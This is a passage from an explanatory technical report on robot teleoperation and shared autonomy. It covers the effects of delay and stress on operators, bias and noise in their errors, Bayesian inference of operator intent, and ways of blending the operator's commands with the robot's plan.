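Shorter delays seem to do less harm. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025), 29 students drove through a simulated city with pedestrians, traffic lights and cars to overtake. Increasing the delay from 50 to 150 milliseconds had no significant effect on completion times, crashes or reported workload. The students crashed three times at 150 milliseconds and never at 50, which is too few crashes to tell whether the longer delay made them more likely.

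Longer delays clearly harm performance. Musicant and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Brudnak in which a 500-millisecond delay cut speed by 30 percent and increased path deviation by 148 percent. Adding a predictive display recovered much of the lost speed but only some of the lost accuracy.

Musicant and colleagues tested a predictive display too, and at 150 milliseconds it did not help overall. When drivers turned left across traffic, their hardest braking was more than twice as strong with the display as in the 50-millisecond condition without it. The display drew the car's predicted position as an extension of the car. The extension vanished when the car stopped, because a stationary car has no distance to predict, and reappeared when the car moved off. Musicant and colleagues suggest that its reappearance may have made drivers think they were further into the junction than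 they intended.

### What stress and extra tasks do

Researchers often use "stress" and "workload" interchangeably, but they can have different effects. Workload is how much a task demands compared with what the operator can give. Stress is the operator's reaction to demands, and it can come from a loud noise that requires no work.

In *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment*, Odoh, Landowska and colleagues (2024) had 35 people use one robot arm to control another behind a curtain. Participants watched through two cameras and had to move a ring along a wire without letting the two touch. To increase their workload, the researchers also had them listen to a series of digits and, in the harder versions, say whether each one matched the digit one, two or three places earlier.

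With the hardest memory task, the arm moved at 0.030 metres per second, about 15 percent slower than with the easiest. The number of times the ring touched the wire did not change significantly. Participants may therefore have slowed down to protect their accuracy, whereas operators with a deadline might have had to accept more errors. But it is hard to say how strong the evidence is, because the difference in speed was only just significant and the analysis treated 420 trials as if each came from a different person, although each participant had completed 12.

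Sam, Natarajan and Gombolay (2023), in *Stress and Performance in Human-Robot Space Teleoperation Tasks*, tried to change operators' stress. Twenty people used a robot arm to dock a model satellite, fold a pair of jeans and trace a river-shaped slot with a metal rod. Before some rounds, they meditated, did breathing exercises or listened to Beethoven. During other rounds, they heard an 80-decibel police siren, sometimes while answering arithmetic questions aloud.

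These conditions affected perceived stress only in the satellite task, where people found the siren with arithmetic more stressful than breathing exercises or meditation. Yet performance in that task was related to earlier experience with robots but not significantly related to stress. In the river task, performance was related strongly to perceived workload and more weakly to perceived stress. People rated both after each round, so a bad round may have made them feel stressed, rather than the reverse.

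The same laboratory later ran the river task with 24 people. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Say Stress “Sweet Spot” Can Improve Remote Operator's Performance* (2025), most people performed better as stress increased, and worse when they had more to do. Matthew Gombolay, who runs the laboratory, takes this as support for the Yerkes–Dodson law, the much-disputed claim that performance peaks at a moderate level of stress. But the lead author's description supports only the claim that performance improves as stress rises, not that it falls when stress gets too high. Performance fell when people had extra tasks, which divide an operator's attention whether or not they cause stress. Georgia Tech's account gives no effect sizes, so the benefit of stress could be small.

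These findings don't justify deliberately stressing operators to make them concentrate. Sam and colleagues cite surgical research by Moorthy and others in which time pressure, background noise and mental arithmetic each impaired dexterity and increased errors. Moderate stress may help someone who would otherwise be bored, but a surgeon or a driver in traffic is probably under enough stress already.

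Practice can reduce the pressure that people feel without changing the deadline. In *Practice Makes Perfect* (2025), people operated a robot on a task that simulated assembly on the Moon. Those who had trained on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings, reported 36 percent less time pressure and finished sooner than those who had not. But both groups found the task about equally mentally demanding.

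### Feeling better and performing better

If frustration makes operators perform worse, software might help by stepping in when it detects frustration. Liang, Tian and colleagues tested this in *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) with 30 people who each controlled two robot arms, one with each hand. They put blocks in a cup, slotted test tubes into a rack, and held a tube with one robot arm while using the other to drop a block into it.

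Ten people worked without help, and another ten got help according to the geometry of the task. For the remaining ten, the software estimated the operator's state from cardiac signals, arm movements and video of the face. If the estimated chance of frustration, fatigue, stress or sadness stayed high enough for a full second, the software took over one arm and moved it towards the target, while the operator kept control of the other. Participants later watched recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt at particular moments.

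People with this affect-aware help labelled 79 percent of those moments as focused or happy, compared with 71 percent for geometry-driven help and 57 percent for no help. They also reported the strongest sense of control. But in the test-tube task, the hardest of the three, they completed 40 percent on average, compared with 53 percent for the unassisted group and 57 percent for the group with geometry-driven help. They also rated that task's mental workload at 8.0 out of 10, compared with 7.4 without help.

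Liang and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences, and with ten people in each group, one group may simply have had better operators. The results are still a reason not to judge performance by an operator's mood, since an operator can feel focused and in control while getting less done.

### Separating bias from noise

An operator's errors can take two forms, whatever their cause. Bias is error in one direction, such as regularly stopping the car too late. Noise is inconsistent error, as when the same operator sometimes stops too late and sometimes too early.

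Suppose two operators each stop a car many times at the same line. Ana stops 30 centimetres past the line on average, and her stops typically vary by 5 centimetres. Ben is exactly right on average, but his stops vary by 30 centimetres. Statisticians often measure overall error by squaring each miss and taking the average, which gives:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Ana's mean squared error is 30² + 5² = 925 square centimetres, and Ben's is 0² + 30² = 900. On this measure they are about equally inaccurate, but they need different help. Ana's display could show the car's front bumper 30 centimetres further forward, which would remove nearly all of her error. The same correction would make Ben worse, because he would stop 30 centimetres early on average and vary just as much.

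If Ben could judge the distance four times independently, the average would vary by only 15 centimetres, because the scatter of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements. Averaging would not reduce Ana's bias. It would also help Ben little if all four judgements came from the same blurred video, because their errors would not be independent.

Time pressure can increase noise, bias or both. In the drift-diffusion model, lowering the threshold lets random fluctuations decide the answer more often. If the running total also starts closer to "open" than to "closed", perhaps because most lanes are open, more of the errors will be "open". This bias is strongest when the operator is hurried, because there is less time for evidence to overcome the starting point. An operator who is reliable at an ordinary pace might therefore become too permissive when requests pile up.

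In a company with many operators, differences between them add another layer of noise. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) popularised the distinction between stable differences among people and changes in one person from one occasion to the next. If strict and lenient operators receive cars at random, the company's decisions will be noisy even if each operator is perfectly consistent. Training operators to apply a common standard would reduce this noise, but giving them more rest probably would not.

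### When quick decisions are good ones

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein came to a more favourable view of fast decisions under pressure than this report has presented so far. He had interviewed fireground commanders, who direct crews at burning buildings. They usually described recognising a familiar type of situation rather than comparing options. Recognising it brought to mind a typical response, the signs to watch for and what to expect next. If they had time, they imagined carrying out the response, and used it unless they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

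In his best-known case, a lieutenant was fighting what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. The water had too little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for such a fire. He didn't know why, but he ordered his crew out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement.

This is compatible with the drift-diffusion model, because skill can raise the drift instead of lowering the threshold. With a threshold of 1, doubling the drift from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 88 to 98 percent and cuts the decision time from 0.76 to 0.48 seconds. A fast answer can therefore mean that the operator collected too little evidence or knew where to look.

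Expertise does not remove the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared chess players in normal and very fast games and found that speed harmed weaker players' moves more than masters' moves. But Chabris and Hearst (2003) found that even grandmasters made more serious errors in faster games.

Klein later examined his disagreements with Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment with regular patterns, and enough practice and feedback to learn them. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel just as sure where there is no pattern to learn.

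I think remote operation often meets these conditions only in part. Surgeons practise similar procedures many times and see at once if an instrument has slipped. A robotaxi's remote assistant may answer a question and move on to the next car without learning that the first one got stuck two streets later. The assistant also sees mostly unusual situations, because those are when cars tend to ask for help. And the video leaves out cues that experienced people may depend on, as the lieutenant depended on heat and sound. A good driver might therefore quickly and confidently recognise the wrong pattern on a screen.

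A company can help operators learn by telling them what happened after each decision and replaying rare cases until they become familiar. Until then, operators should have more time for unusual cases, because they are less likely to have learned a pattern that fits.

### Some variability is information

The lieutenant gave an order that was unusual for a kitchen fire, and his crew survived because of it. Software that treated every unusual action as noise would have classified the order as a mistake.

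A made-up example shows how informative such a departure might be. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis request permission to pass an obstacle, and 20 of the routes contain a hazard that the software has missed, such as a fire hose. An expert notices 16 of these hazards and refuses those requests. She also refuses 49 of the 980 safe requests because of slips or excessive caution. Of her 65 refusals, 16 involve a real hazard, or about 25 percent, compared with 2 percent of all requests.

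A novice who notices only 6 of the hazards and refuses 98 safe requests gives a weaker signal, because only about 6 percent of the novice's refusals involve a hazard. Most refusals by either operator are mistaken, but the expert's are much better evidence that the car should check again. The meaning of an unusual answer can therefore depend on who gives it, and a system that averages all its operators together loses that information.

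For the same reason, reducing variability is a poor goal by itself. A company could make its operators perfectly consistent by telling them to approve every request, but they would miss the fire hose every time. It is better to ask operators who depart from the usual action what they saw. If they can point to a cue that others can check in the recording, the departure was probably informed. But people cannot always explain a good intuition, as with the lieutenant, who did not know about the basement.

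### How to measure an operator

The most direct way to measure variability is to give an operator the same case more than once. An assessor could mix recorded scenes into a training session and repeat some a few weeks later, mirrored or with different car colours so that the operator does not recognise them. If one operator approves a route both times and another refuses it both times, they differ in skill, attitude to risk or understanding of the scene. If each gives a different answer the second time, something has changed within each of them.

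Estimating an operator's approval rate precisely takes many repeats. An operator who approves a route in 16 of 20 repeats has an approval rate of 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. With 100 repeats, the margin is still about 8 points. Recorded cases also leave out the consequences of a real mistake. The assessor can tell who is right only by knowing the correct answer, because an operator can be consistently wrong.

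To find out why the answers vary, the assessor can change one condition at a time, for example by extending the deadline or adding a second task. Gopinath and colleagues tested memory and slips separately. For the memory test, they showed people a robot movement and asked them to choose the sip or puff that commands it. For the slip test, they showed the name of a sip or puff and asked people to produce it. Someone who passes the memory test but fails the slip test knows the controls and needs a better interface or a filter for slips. The tests allowed five seconds per answer, so they may miss errors that appear only when people have less time or something else to attend to.

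Response times are easy to record and help to separate haste from difficulty, provided that the assessor also knows how accurate the answers were. But they include everything between the request and the click, so an operator may look slow because the video took two seconds to load, or fast because she pressed "yes" without looking.

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, asks people to rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. It can reveal effort that good performance hides, but people have to stop work to fill it in. Odoh and colleagues found in pilot sessions that this interrupted their sensor recordings and took too long, so they asked for three quick spoken ratings instead. A rating given after the task also averages out brief periods of difficulty, and two people may score the same workload differently.

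Measuring physiological signals avoids the interruption, but the signals are hard to interpret. In Odoh and colleagues' experiment, pulse and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, changed slightly when people moved the robot arm. Neither changed significantly as the memory task got harder, although people said the task did get harder. Chen and colleagues had more success with electrical activity in the brain, which changed significantly between delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds, before driving got measurably worse. That change could be an early sign of extra effort, but the evidence comes from the same ten people.

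Liang and colleagues' software combined several signals but identified the operator's state correctly only 26 percent of the time. It did better than the other systems they tried, but operators were focused for most of the task, so software that always guessed "focused" would probably have scored higher. Some operators looked tense while concentrating well, and others smiled while confused. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, note that such body signals vary a lot between people and within one person, so software has to learn what is normal for each operator and keep updating that baseline.

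The operator's control movements may be a more practical signal, since the system records them anyway. *Predicting Subjective Usability from Kinematic Data in IMU-Based Robotic Teleoperation* links irregular movements to a worse experience. Odoh and colleagues concluded that robot performance distinguished levels of workload better than most of their body sensors did. But movements can also become jerky because the network has slowed down or the task requires small corrections. An assessor who records the latency and the task alongside the movements can at least check for those causes before concluding that the operator is tired.

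## Inferring what the operator wants from imperfect commands

An assessor can study an operator over many sessions, but the autonomous system has to respond to each command as it arrives. A push on the joystick moves the machine and is also evidence of what the operator is trying to reach. To use that evidence, the software needs an assumption about how people choose their commands. The inference goes wrong most often when the software overestimates how carefully operators choose or how much they know.

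### From a command to a belief

Suppose an operator is steering a robot arm towards either a cup on the left (goal A) or a glass on the right (goal B). The noisy-rational model gives the probability of each move she might make:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The left side means "the probability of the action, given the goal". The value measures how much the action helps with that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the software divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the operator picks the better action. At β = 0 she moves at random, and at a very high β she almost never makes a poor move. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used a model of this kind in 2009 to explain how people infer each other's goals, and roboticists adopted it.

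If the operator wants the cup, let a move to the left have a value of 1 and a move to the right a value of 0. If she wants the glass, the values are reversed. At β = 2, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so an operator who wants the cup moves left with probability 7.39/8.39, or 88 percent. An operator who wants the glass moves left 12 percent of the time.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each goal:

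P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the move. If both goals start at 50 percent, one move left raises the probability of the cup to 88 percent. Each further move left multiplies the odds of the cup by 7.39. At β = 0.5, each move left multiplies the odds by only 1.65.

| Moves towards A | Belief in A at β = 2 | Belief in A at β = 0.5 |
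|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 73% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 82% |

The prior also affects the result. If operators in this kitchen have chosen the glass nine times out of ten, one move to the left at β = 2 raises the probability of the cup only from 10 to 45 percent. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, list this sensitivity to priors and modelling choices as the main drawback of Bayesian methods. An advantage of these methods is that an engineer can read and change the assumptions. Neural networks that learn to map movements directly to intentions need fewer explicit assumptions, but they need a lot of good data about people, which is hard to collect, and engineers often cannot see why a network reached its answer.

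### How the machine becomes sure and wrong

The table shows that overestimating β makes the software overconfident. Suppose the operator's true β is 0.5 because she is new to the controls, but the software uses 2. After three moves to the left, it assigns the cup a probability of 99.8 percent when the correct figure is 82 percent. The software's estimate implies an error in about one in 400 such cases, but the actual rate will be about one in six.

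An operator like this who wants the glass will start with three moves to the left about 5 percent of the time. She then has to make three moves to the right just to bring the software's estimate back to 50 percent, and if the software has already started to pull the arm towards the cup, she has to make those moves against that pull.

Counting the same evidence more than once has a similar effect. If the operator's hand twitches to the left for 0.3 seconds and the software reads the joystick ten times a second, it records three moves. The software applies Bayes' rule as if these readings were independent, although they all come from one twitch. At β = 2, its belief that the operator wants the cup therefore rises to 99.8 percent instead of 88. Reading the joystick 30 times a second would make this worse, because the same twitch would count as nine moves.

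Averaging the readings softens a twitch but only partly solves the problem. If the software averages the last two seconds of input and updates its belief at every reading, consecutive averages share nearly all their data, and a weakened twitch stays in the calculation for two seconds. Lowering β can compensate by making each reading count for less. The software could also update only once per distinct movement, but it would then have to determine where one movement ends and the next begins.

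### Letting the operator change her mind

In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall (2019) built an early system that allowed for several of these errors. It compared the user's joystick command with the command the software would have chosen for each goal, and also used the distance from the gripper to each object. It averaged the commands over two seconds. Jain and Argall set β to 0.045, the value that best predicted people's goals in a pilot experiment.

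That number can't be compared directly with the much larger 2 in the example, because β depends on the units of value. If a designer doubles every value and halves β, the predictions stay the same. A designer therefore can't simply copy a β fitted for one robot to another that scores actions differently.

The system also assumed a 10 percent chance at each step that the user had switched to another goal. In the two-goal example at β = 2, this assumption lowers the belief in the cup after three moves to the left from 99.8 to 98 percent, and further moves to the left cannot raise it much higher. But the software adjusts much faster when the user changes goals. If the fourth move is to the right, the belief in the cup drops to 51 percent, whereas software that assumes a fixed goal would still give the cup 98 percent.

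Jain and Argall tested the system with 12 people who had never operated a robot arm. They used a joystick to retrieve objects, pour and put things away, and in some trials they changed goals halfway. An older method, which judged the whole path so far and assumed a single goal, recognised intentions sooner but often gave a high probability to the wrong goal after a change. The new system gave the true goal a significantly higher probability in the trials where the goal changed.

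People also finished faster with the new system's assistance than without any, and fastest when the system used both distance and joystick commands. But they did all the unassisted trials first, then those with distance alone, then those with both, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

The same participants also watched the arm replay 30 movements that an expert had recorded, and named the object it was heading for. The software was both correct and confident more often than they were, partly because people preferred saying "not sure" to guessing. It is often better for an assistive robot not to guess either, since Jain and Argall point out that help towards the wrong goal can be worse than no help.

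### Estimating β during the interaction

Jain and Argall fitted β in advance, so it does not change when an operator gets tired halfway through a shift. The software can instead infer β along with the goal. If there are two possible goals, and the software starts by treating β = 2 and β = 0.5 as equally likely, it has four explanations to compare, one for each pair of a goal and a β.

After three moves to the left, software that also estimates β gives a 94 percent probability that the operator wants the cup, which is between the two columns of the table. Suppose the operator then moves right twice. A reliable operator would rarely reverse so often, so the probability that β is 2 falls to 17 percent, and the probability of the cup falls to 67 percent. Software with β fixed at 2 would still give the cup 88 percent, the same as after a single move to the left.

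Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone that had to fly around a walking person. Although a pedestrian is not an operator, the drone likewise had to infer the person's destination from their movements. Fisac and colleagues also reinterpreted β as "model confidence", because a low value may mean only that the software's model doesn't predict the behavior of a sensible person well.

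Researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with a drone. In one setting, each person walked around a coffee spill that the drone's software did not represent. Software that assumed a β of 10 kept predicting a straight walk to the goal, so the drone came dangerously close to the person. With a β of 0.05, the predictions spread so widely that the drone made large detours. Software that estimated β as the person walked almost always kept the drone at a safe distance, and the drone reached its destination sooner than with either fixed value.

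In another setting, people walked to two places on the software's list and then to a third that was not on it. All three versions kept about the same distance, but the drone that estimated β arrived several seconds earlier. When people walked straight to a known goal, estimating β made little difference.

These results support estimating β, but the comparison favored estimation. The two fixed values were extremes, and a moderate value might have done nearly as well. The recorded people also could not react to the drone as an operator would. Hoffman and colleagues warn that people adapt to a robot so readily that its inferences about them soon become outdated.

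Older systems could not track many explanations at once in real time. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses a graphics processor to do so. The software randomly draws many pairs of a goal and a β, in proportion to the current belief, and simulates a possible walk for each pair in parallel. The person will probably be where many of the simulated walks end up.

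This is about 300 times faster than the equivalent calculation on an ordinary processor, and it produces 125 predictions a second for several people at once. Because the software stores a probability for each pair, it can represent someone who may be either walking purposefully to one shelf or wandering towards another. For a remote operator, though, the network will usually be slower than the software, and a new prediction every 8 milliseconds doesn't help much if the command behind it is already 150 milliseconds old.

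### Modelling slips at the interface

With a low β, every poor command counts as the same kind of noise, but an operator using a sip-and-puff interface may keep repeating one particular mistake, such as puffing too hard. Gopinath and colleagues used each person's results on the memory and slip tests to model these mistakes separately. Their software starts with the action that would make sense next, then estimates which sip or puff the person would try to produce for it and which one the sensor would register.

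A made-up example shows how this can override the sensor reading. Suppose the next sensible action is 90 percent likely to be "move forward", which takes a soft puff, and 10 percent likely to be "switch direction", which takes a hard puff. When this person tries a soft puff, it comes out hard 20 percent of the time, and when she tries a hard puff, it comes out hard 90 percent of the time. If the sensor registers a hard puff, the weights are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for an intended soft puff and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for an intended hard one, so she is twice as likely to have wanted a soft puff.

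Ten people used such an interface to steer a simulated robot along set paths in 360 trials. They could control only one direction of movement or the rotation at a time, and had to switch between these modes. The software sometimes allowed suspected slips, sometimes blocked them, and sometimes replaced them with the command it inferred. It blocked or replaced a command only when it was fairly certain.

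Replacing slips worked best, with people finishing fastest, completing more trials and reporting less workload. Blocking slips made people slower than they were with no help. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that without help, two wrong switches could accidentally lead to the right mode, while the software blocked the same wrong command each time. Participants still rated blocking as easier and more efficient than no help. Gopinath and colleagues think blocking might suit training because it makes people find the right command themselves.

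Inference was easier in the test than it would be in a kitchen because the software had the path and therefore the correct next action. In an open task, it would have to infer the goal from the same commands it is meant to correct. The benefit also shrank in simulations when users often misremembered the controls, so users still need to learn them.

### Modelling mistaken ideas about the machine

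An operator may give exactly the command she intended and still miss her target because she misunderstands how the machine responds. If she thinks a robot arm moves more slowly than it does, she will hold the joystick too long while reaching for a cup, and the arm will slide past it towards a glass. Software that assumes she knows the arm's true speed will infer that she wants the glass.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, proposed that many actions that look poor would be good if the machine worked the way the operator thinks it does. Their software first uses tasks with known goals to learn how the operator thinks the machine responds to commands. It can then infer what result the operator expected from a command and choose the command that produces that result. They tested the idea in simulation and with 12 people, who controlled a spacecraft in a computer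 landing game better with this help.

The software needs those earlier tasks because one overshoot is ambiguous. Suppose the operator has an 80 percent chance of making a long push if she wants the glass and knows the arm's speed, or if she wants the cup and thinks the arm is slow. In the other two combinations, the chance is 10 percent. If the software assumes that she knows the speed, one long push makes the glass 89 percent likely to be her goal. If it treats both beliefs about the speed as equally likely, the push leaves each goal at 50 percent. If earlier tasks make it 90 percent likely that she thinks the arm is slow, the same push makes the cup 81 percent likely.

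The same calculation can include beliefs about the surroundings. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes an observer that lists every combination of a goal and a starting state of the environment, then multiplies the weight of each by the probability of every action it sees. A remote operator's delayed view could be included in the same way, as a belief that the cyclist is still where the video shows. But the number of combinations grows quickly, since ten goals, five ideas about the machine and four values of β already make 200.

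Gopinath and colleagues criticise the approach of Reddy and colleagues for attributing every poor command to the operator's false idea of the machine. But if an operator has no trouble with the interface and misjudges the robot's speed, Gopinath and colleagues' own software could wrongly attribute the poor command to trouble with the interface. Each model is useful when it includes the operator's actual mistake, but may otherwise attribute that mistake to the wrong cause.

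### Modelling attitude to risk

The noisy-rational model is particularly poor at predicting the choices of people who consistently avoid risk. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $100 and an 80 percent chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the certain $100. If value means average winnings, then at every β above zero the model predicts that most people will gamble. Its closest fit to what people do is at β = 0, where it predicts that they are equally likely to choose either option.

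Kwon and colleagues modelled people's choices with cumulative prospect theory, from behavioural economics, instead of average winnings. In this theory, people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and treat small probabilities as if they were larger. The researchers tested it on drivers deciding whether to stop at a light that was turning red, and on people stacking cups with a robot, who could build an unstable tower quickly or a stable one slowly. The risk-aware model predicted their choices better than the noisy-rational model, and a robot that used it worked with them more safely and efficiently.

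A model of risk can keep software from mistaking a remote operator's caution for a different goal. For example, an operator reaching for a cup might steer the arm in a wide curve around a full glass. Software that assumes she cares only about short paths will treat the curve as evidence that she wants something on the far side of the table. If the software also accounts for the fact that she tends to keep clear of things that spill, the curve is only very weak evidence about her goal.

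### When no listed goal fits

All the calculations so far compare goals on a list. Their probabilities always add up to 100 percent, even if the operator wants something that isn't on the list. Suppose she is reaching for an unlisted spoon that lies slightly nearer the cup than the glass, and each of her moves is 1.5 times as likely for the cup as for the glass. The probability the software gives the cup rises with each move and reaches 98 percent after ten, even though she never wanted the cup.

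Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their software finds which listed explanation fits best and also checks whether it fits well, by estimating β for each demonstration or push a person gives the robot arm. If β is very low even for the best explanation, the software learns little from that input.

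In tests, checking how well a correction fit the robot's known goals kept the arm from learning false preferences when a person corrected it for a reason it could not represent. For example, a robot without this check would interpret a push away from an unfamiliar object as a wish to change the arm's height. Software that detects a poor fit can also prompt the operator for a few demonstrations and add the new goal to its list.

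But a low β does not show whether the operator is tired, has a goal missing from the software's list, or is looking at an outdated image. The software should at least stop increasing its help until it has better evidence.

Another approach does without the list. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, consider a robot on a search-and-rescue mission. The robot has a final destination, but only the operator, watching the camera, can spot people who need help on the way. Their software predicts a cone-shaped region where the operator probably wants the robot to go next. It plans a path within the cone, then from there to the final destination.

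In a study with ten people, operators spent 60 percent less time giving commands than when they drove the robot entirely by hand, and the robot kept 13 percent more distance from obstacles. The time saved was about 10 percent when compared with a simpler kind of shared control, which is a fairer baseline for judging what predicting the region adds. Zhang and colleagues trained the software entirely on simulated operators, so it avoids a fixed list of goals, but its performance still depends on how realistically those operators steer.

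### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

All of these repairs add an assumption about how the operator errs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. A person's actions depend on both what she wants and how she turns wants into actions, and an observer sees only the actions.

In the two-goal example, suppose an operator moves left 88 percent of the time. She may want the cup and choose with β = 2, or she may want the glass and usually pick the worse move, which amounts to β = −2. She may also want neither and have a habit of pushing left. All three explanations predict the same move probabilities, so even a million more moves in that situation would not distinguish them. The difference doesn't matter for software that only predicts her next push, but it matters for software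 that helps her, which would steer toward the cup under the first explanation and toward the glass under the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior need not identify what she wants. "She wants exactly what she does" and "she wants the opposite" are both very simple explanations. A true account of her goals, habits and biases is more complicated than either, so a rule that favors simplicity would reject it.

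The argument shows that software can't infer what an operator wants from behaviour without assumptions, but a robot's designer can usually make some. Operators rarely work against themselves, and their goals usually last longer than a single brief movement. More usefully, a designer can give the operator a task with a known goal, as Gopinath and colleagues did with their slip test. If she overshoots the target, the software can learn how she errs without also having to guess what she wants. It still has to assume that she errs in the same way on the real task, and that assumption is less safe if the practice session was calm and the real task is not.

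In *Human Irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated many kinds of irrationality and found that people with a systematic bias can reveal more about their goals than perfectly rational people do, if the software models the bias correctly.

In the example of the swerving car, an operator who exaggerates risk can reveal more about her preferences than a rational one. Suppose slowing down costs 2 units, and the software is trying to infer whether the operator puts the cost of hitting a hazard at 100 or 300 units. If the chance of a hazard is 0.5 percent, the expected cost of driving on is 0.5 or 1.5 units. A rational operator drives on in both cases, so the software can't tell from her choice which cost she assigns. An operator who always treats hazards as twice as likely as they are expects to lose 1 or 3 units and slows down only if she puts the cost at 300, so the software can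 infer the cost from her choice.

This works only if the software's model of the operator includes the exaggeration. If the model treats her judgement of the chance as correct, the software will infer from her slowing down that she puts the cost above 400. Chan and colleagues found that modelling a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be so misleading that the software would do better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior. Their evidence comes from simulated people whose biases the researchers had defined, and nobody has such an exact description of a real operator's biases.

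### Evidence from the eyes and the scene

The software can also use the operator's gaze, because people usually look at an object before they reach for it. *Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks* (Fuchs and Belardinelli, 2021) recorded operators' eye movements while they picked up and placed objects with a simulated remote robot. Models trained on these movements predicted the operator's current intention very well, including for new users and new object arrangements. Gaze helps most before the operator has moved the joystick far enough to show a direction. But Jain and Argall note that eye trackers have calibration errors, and an operator may look at the glass because she wants to avoid it.

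The scene can also indicate what the operator wants, and recent systems differ most from earlier ones in how they use this information. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot. The laptop may be closer, but the pot is the sensible place to pour pasta. A model based on distance and direction cannot represent this unless an engineer writes it into the prior.

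Casper uses a vision-language model, a neural network trained on large numbers of images and texts, to infer the user's goal. The model first lists what a person could sensibly do with the objects in view. It then infers which of these goals the user is pursuing from recent camera images, marked to show how the gripper has moved. The model is too slow to control the arm directly, so it runs in the background while the user keeps steering.

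To avoid premature guesses, Casper asks the model the same question several times in parallel and offers help only if enough of the answers agree. The user accepts or rejects the offer by pressing a key. If she accepts, the robot carries out that step by itself, then returns control to her.

Thirteen people used Casper to control a two-armed mobile robot in three household and office tasks. They watched through a camera and steered with a hand controller.

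| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Casper | 88.9% | 219 s |
| No assistance | 76.4% | 256 s |
| Bayesian inference | 45.0% | 253 s |
| Nearest likely goal | 40.3% | 248 s |

The two older kinds of assistance did much worse than no assistance. They often pursued the wrong object, even though they only had to choose the target because Liu and colleagues had Casper choose the type of action.

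The table is not enough to conclude that vision-language models have replaced Bayes' rule. The study with people used a version of Jain and Argall's Bayesian method that uses only the distance to each object, so it did not test the noisy-rational model of joystick commands. Liu and colleagues tested the fuller version on recorded commands, where its average accuracy was similar to the simpler version's and below Casper's. They had also chosen tasks that require common sense. If the operator were choosing among three identical cups, knowing what people do with cups would not help much, and the direction of the joystick would again be the best evidence.

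Casper's confidence check is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on agreement among several answers from one model about the same images. Those answers aren't independent, so they may agree because the model misreads the scene the same way each time. Requiring agreement did reduce false predictions in Liu and colleagues' tests, and they suggest more rigorous statistical methods for future versions. A newer model would probably misread fewer scenes than the GPT-4o they used, but its repeated answers would still share errors.

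Casper also needs quite a lot of steering input before it can infer a goal well. In Liu and colleagues' tests, its accuracy improved as it received more of the user's recent movements, up to about 100 time steps, which suits a slow household task better than a car in traffic. None of the 13 participants had a disability. People with motor impairments are among those who could benefit most, but their commands may be much less regular. Casper can represent a goal only as an action and an object, so an operator who wants the robot to pour the pasta slowly, or to carry the jar around the laptop rather than over it, still has to steer it herself.

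## Combining the operator's command with the machine's plan

Once a user accepts Casper's offer, the robot carries out the whole step alone. In most shared autonomy, the operator and the software move the robot at the same time, so the software needs a rule for how much each contributes. This rule, called arbitration, uses the software's estimate of the operator's goal and has to work even when that estimate is uncertain or wrong.

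### Averaging two commands

The simplest rule is a weighted average, which roboticists call linear blending:

u = (1 − α) × operator's command + α × machine's command

Here u is the command the robot carries out, and α is the machine's share, from 0 for direct teleoperation to 1 for full autonomy. Suppose an operator pushes a gripper straight ahead at 10 centimetres per second. The software predicts that she is reaching for a cup on the left, so it would move the gripper 8 centimetres per second ahead and 6 to the left. At α = 0.5, the gripper moves 9 ahead and 3 to the left.

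Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa proposed in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) that α should grow with the software's confidence in its prediction. According to Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, their experiments measured confidence by distance:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

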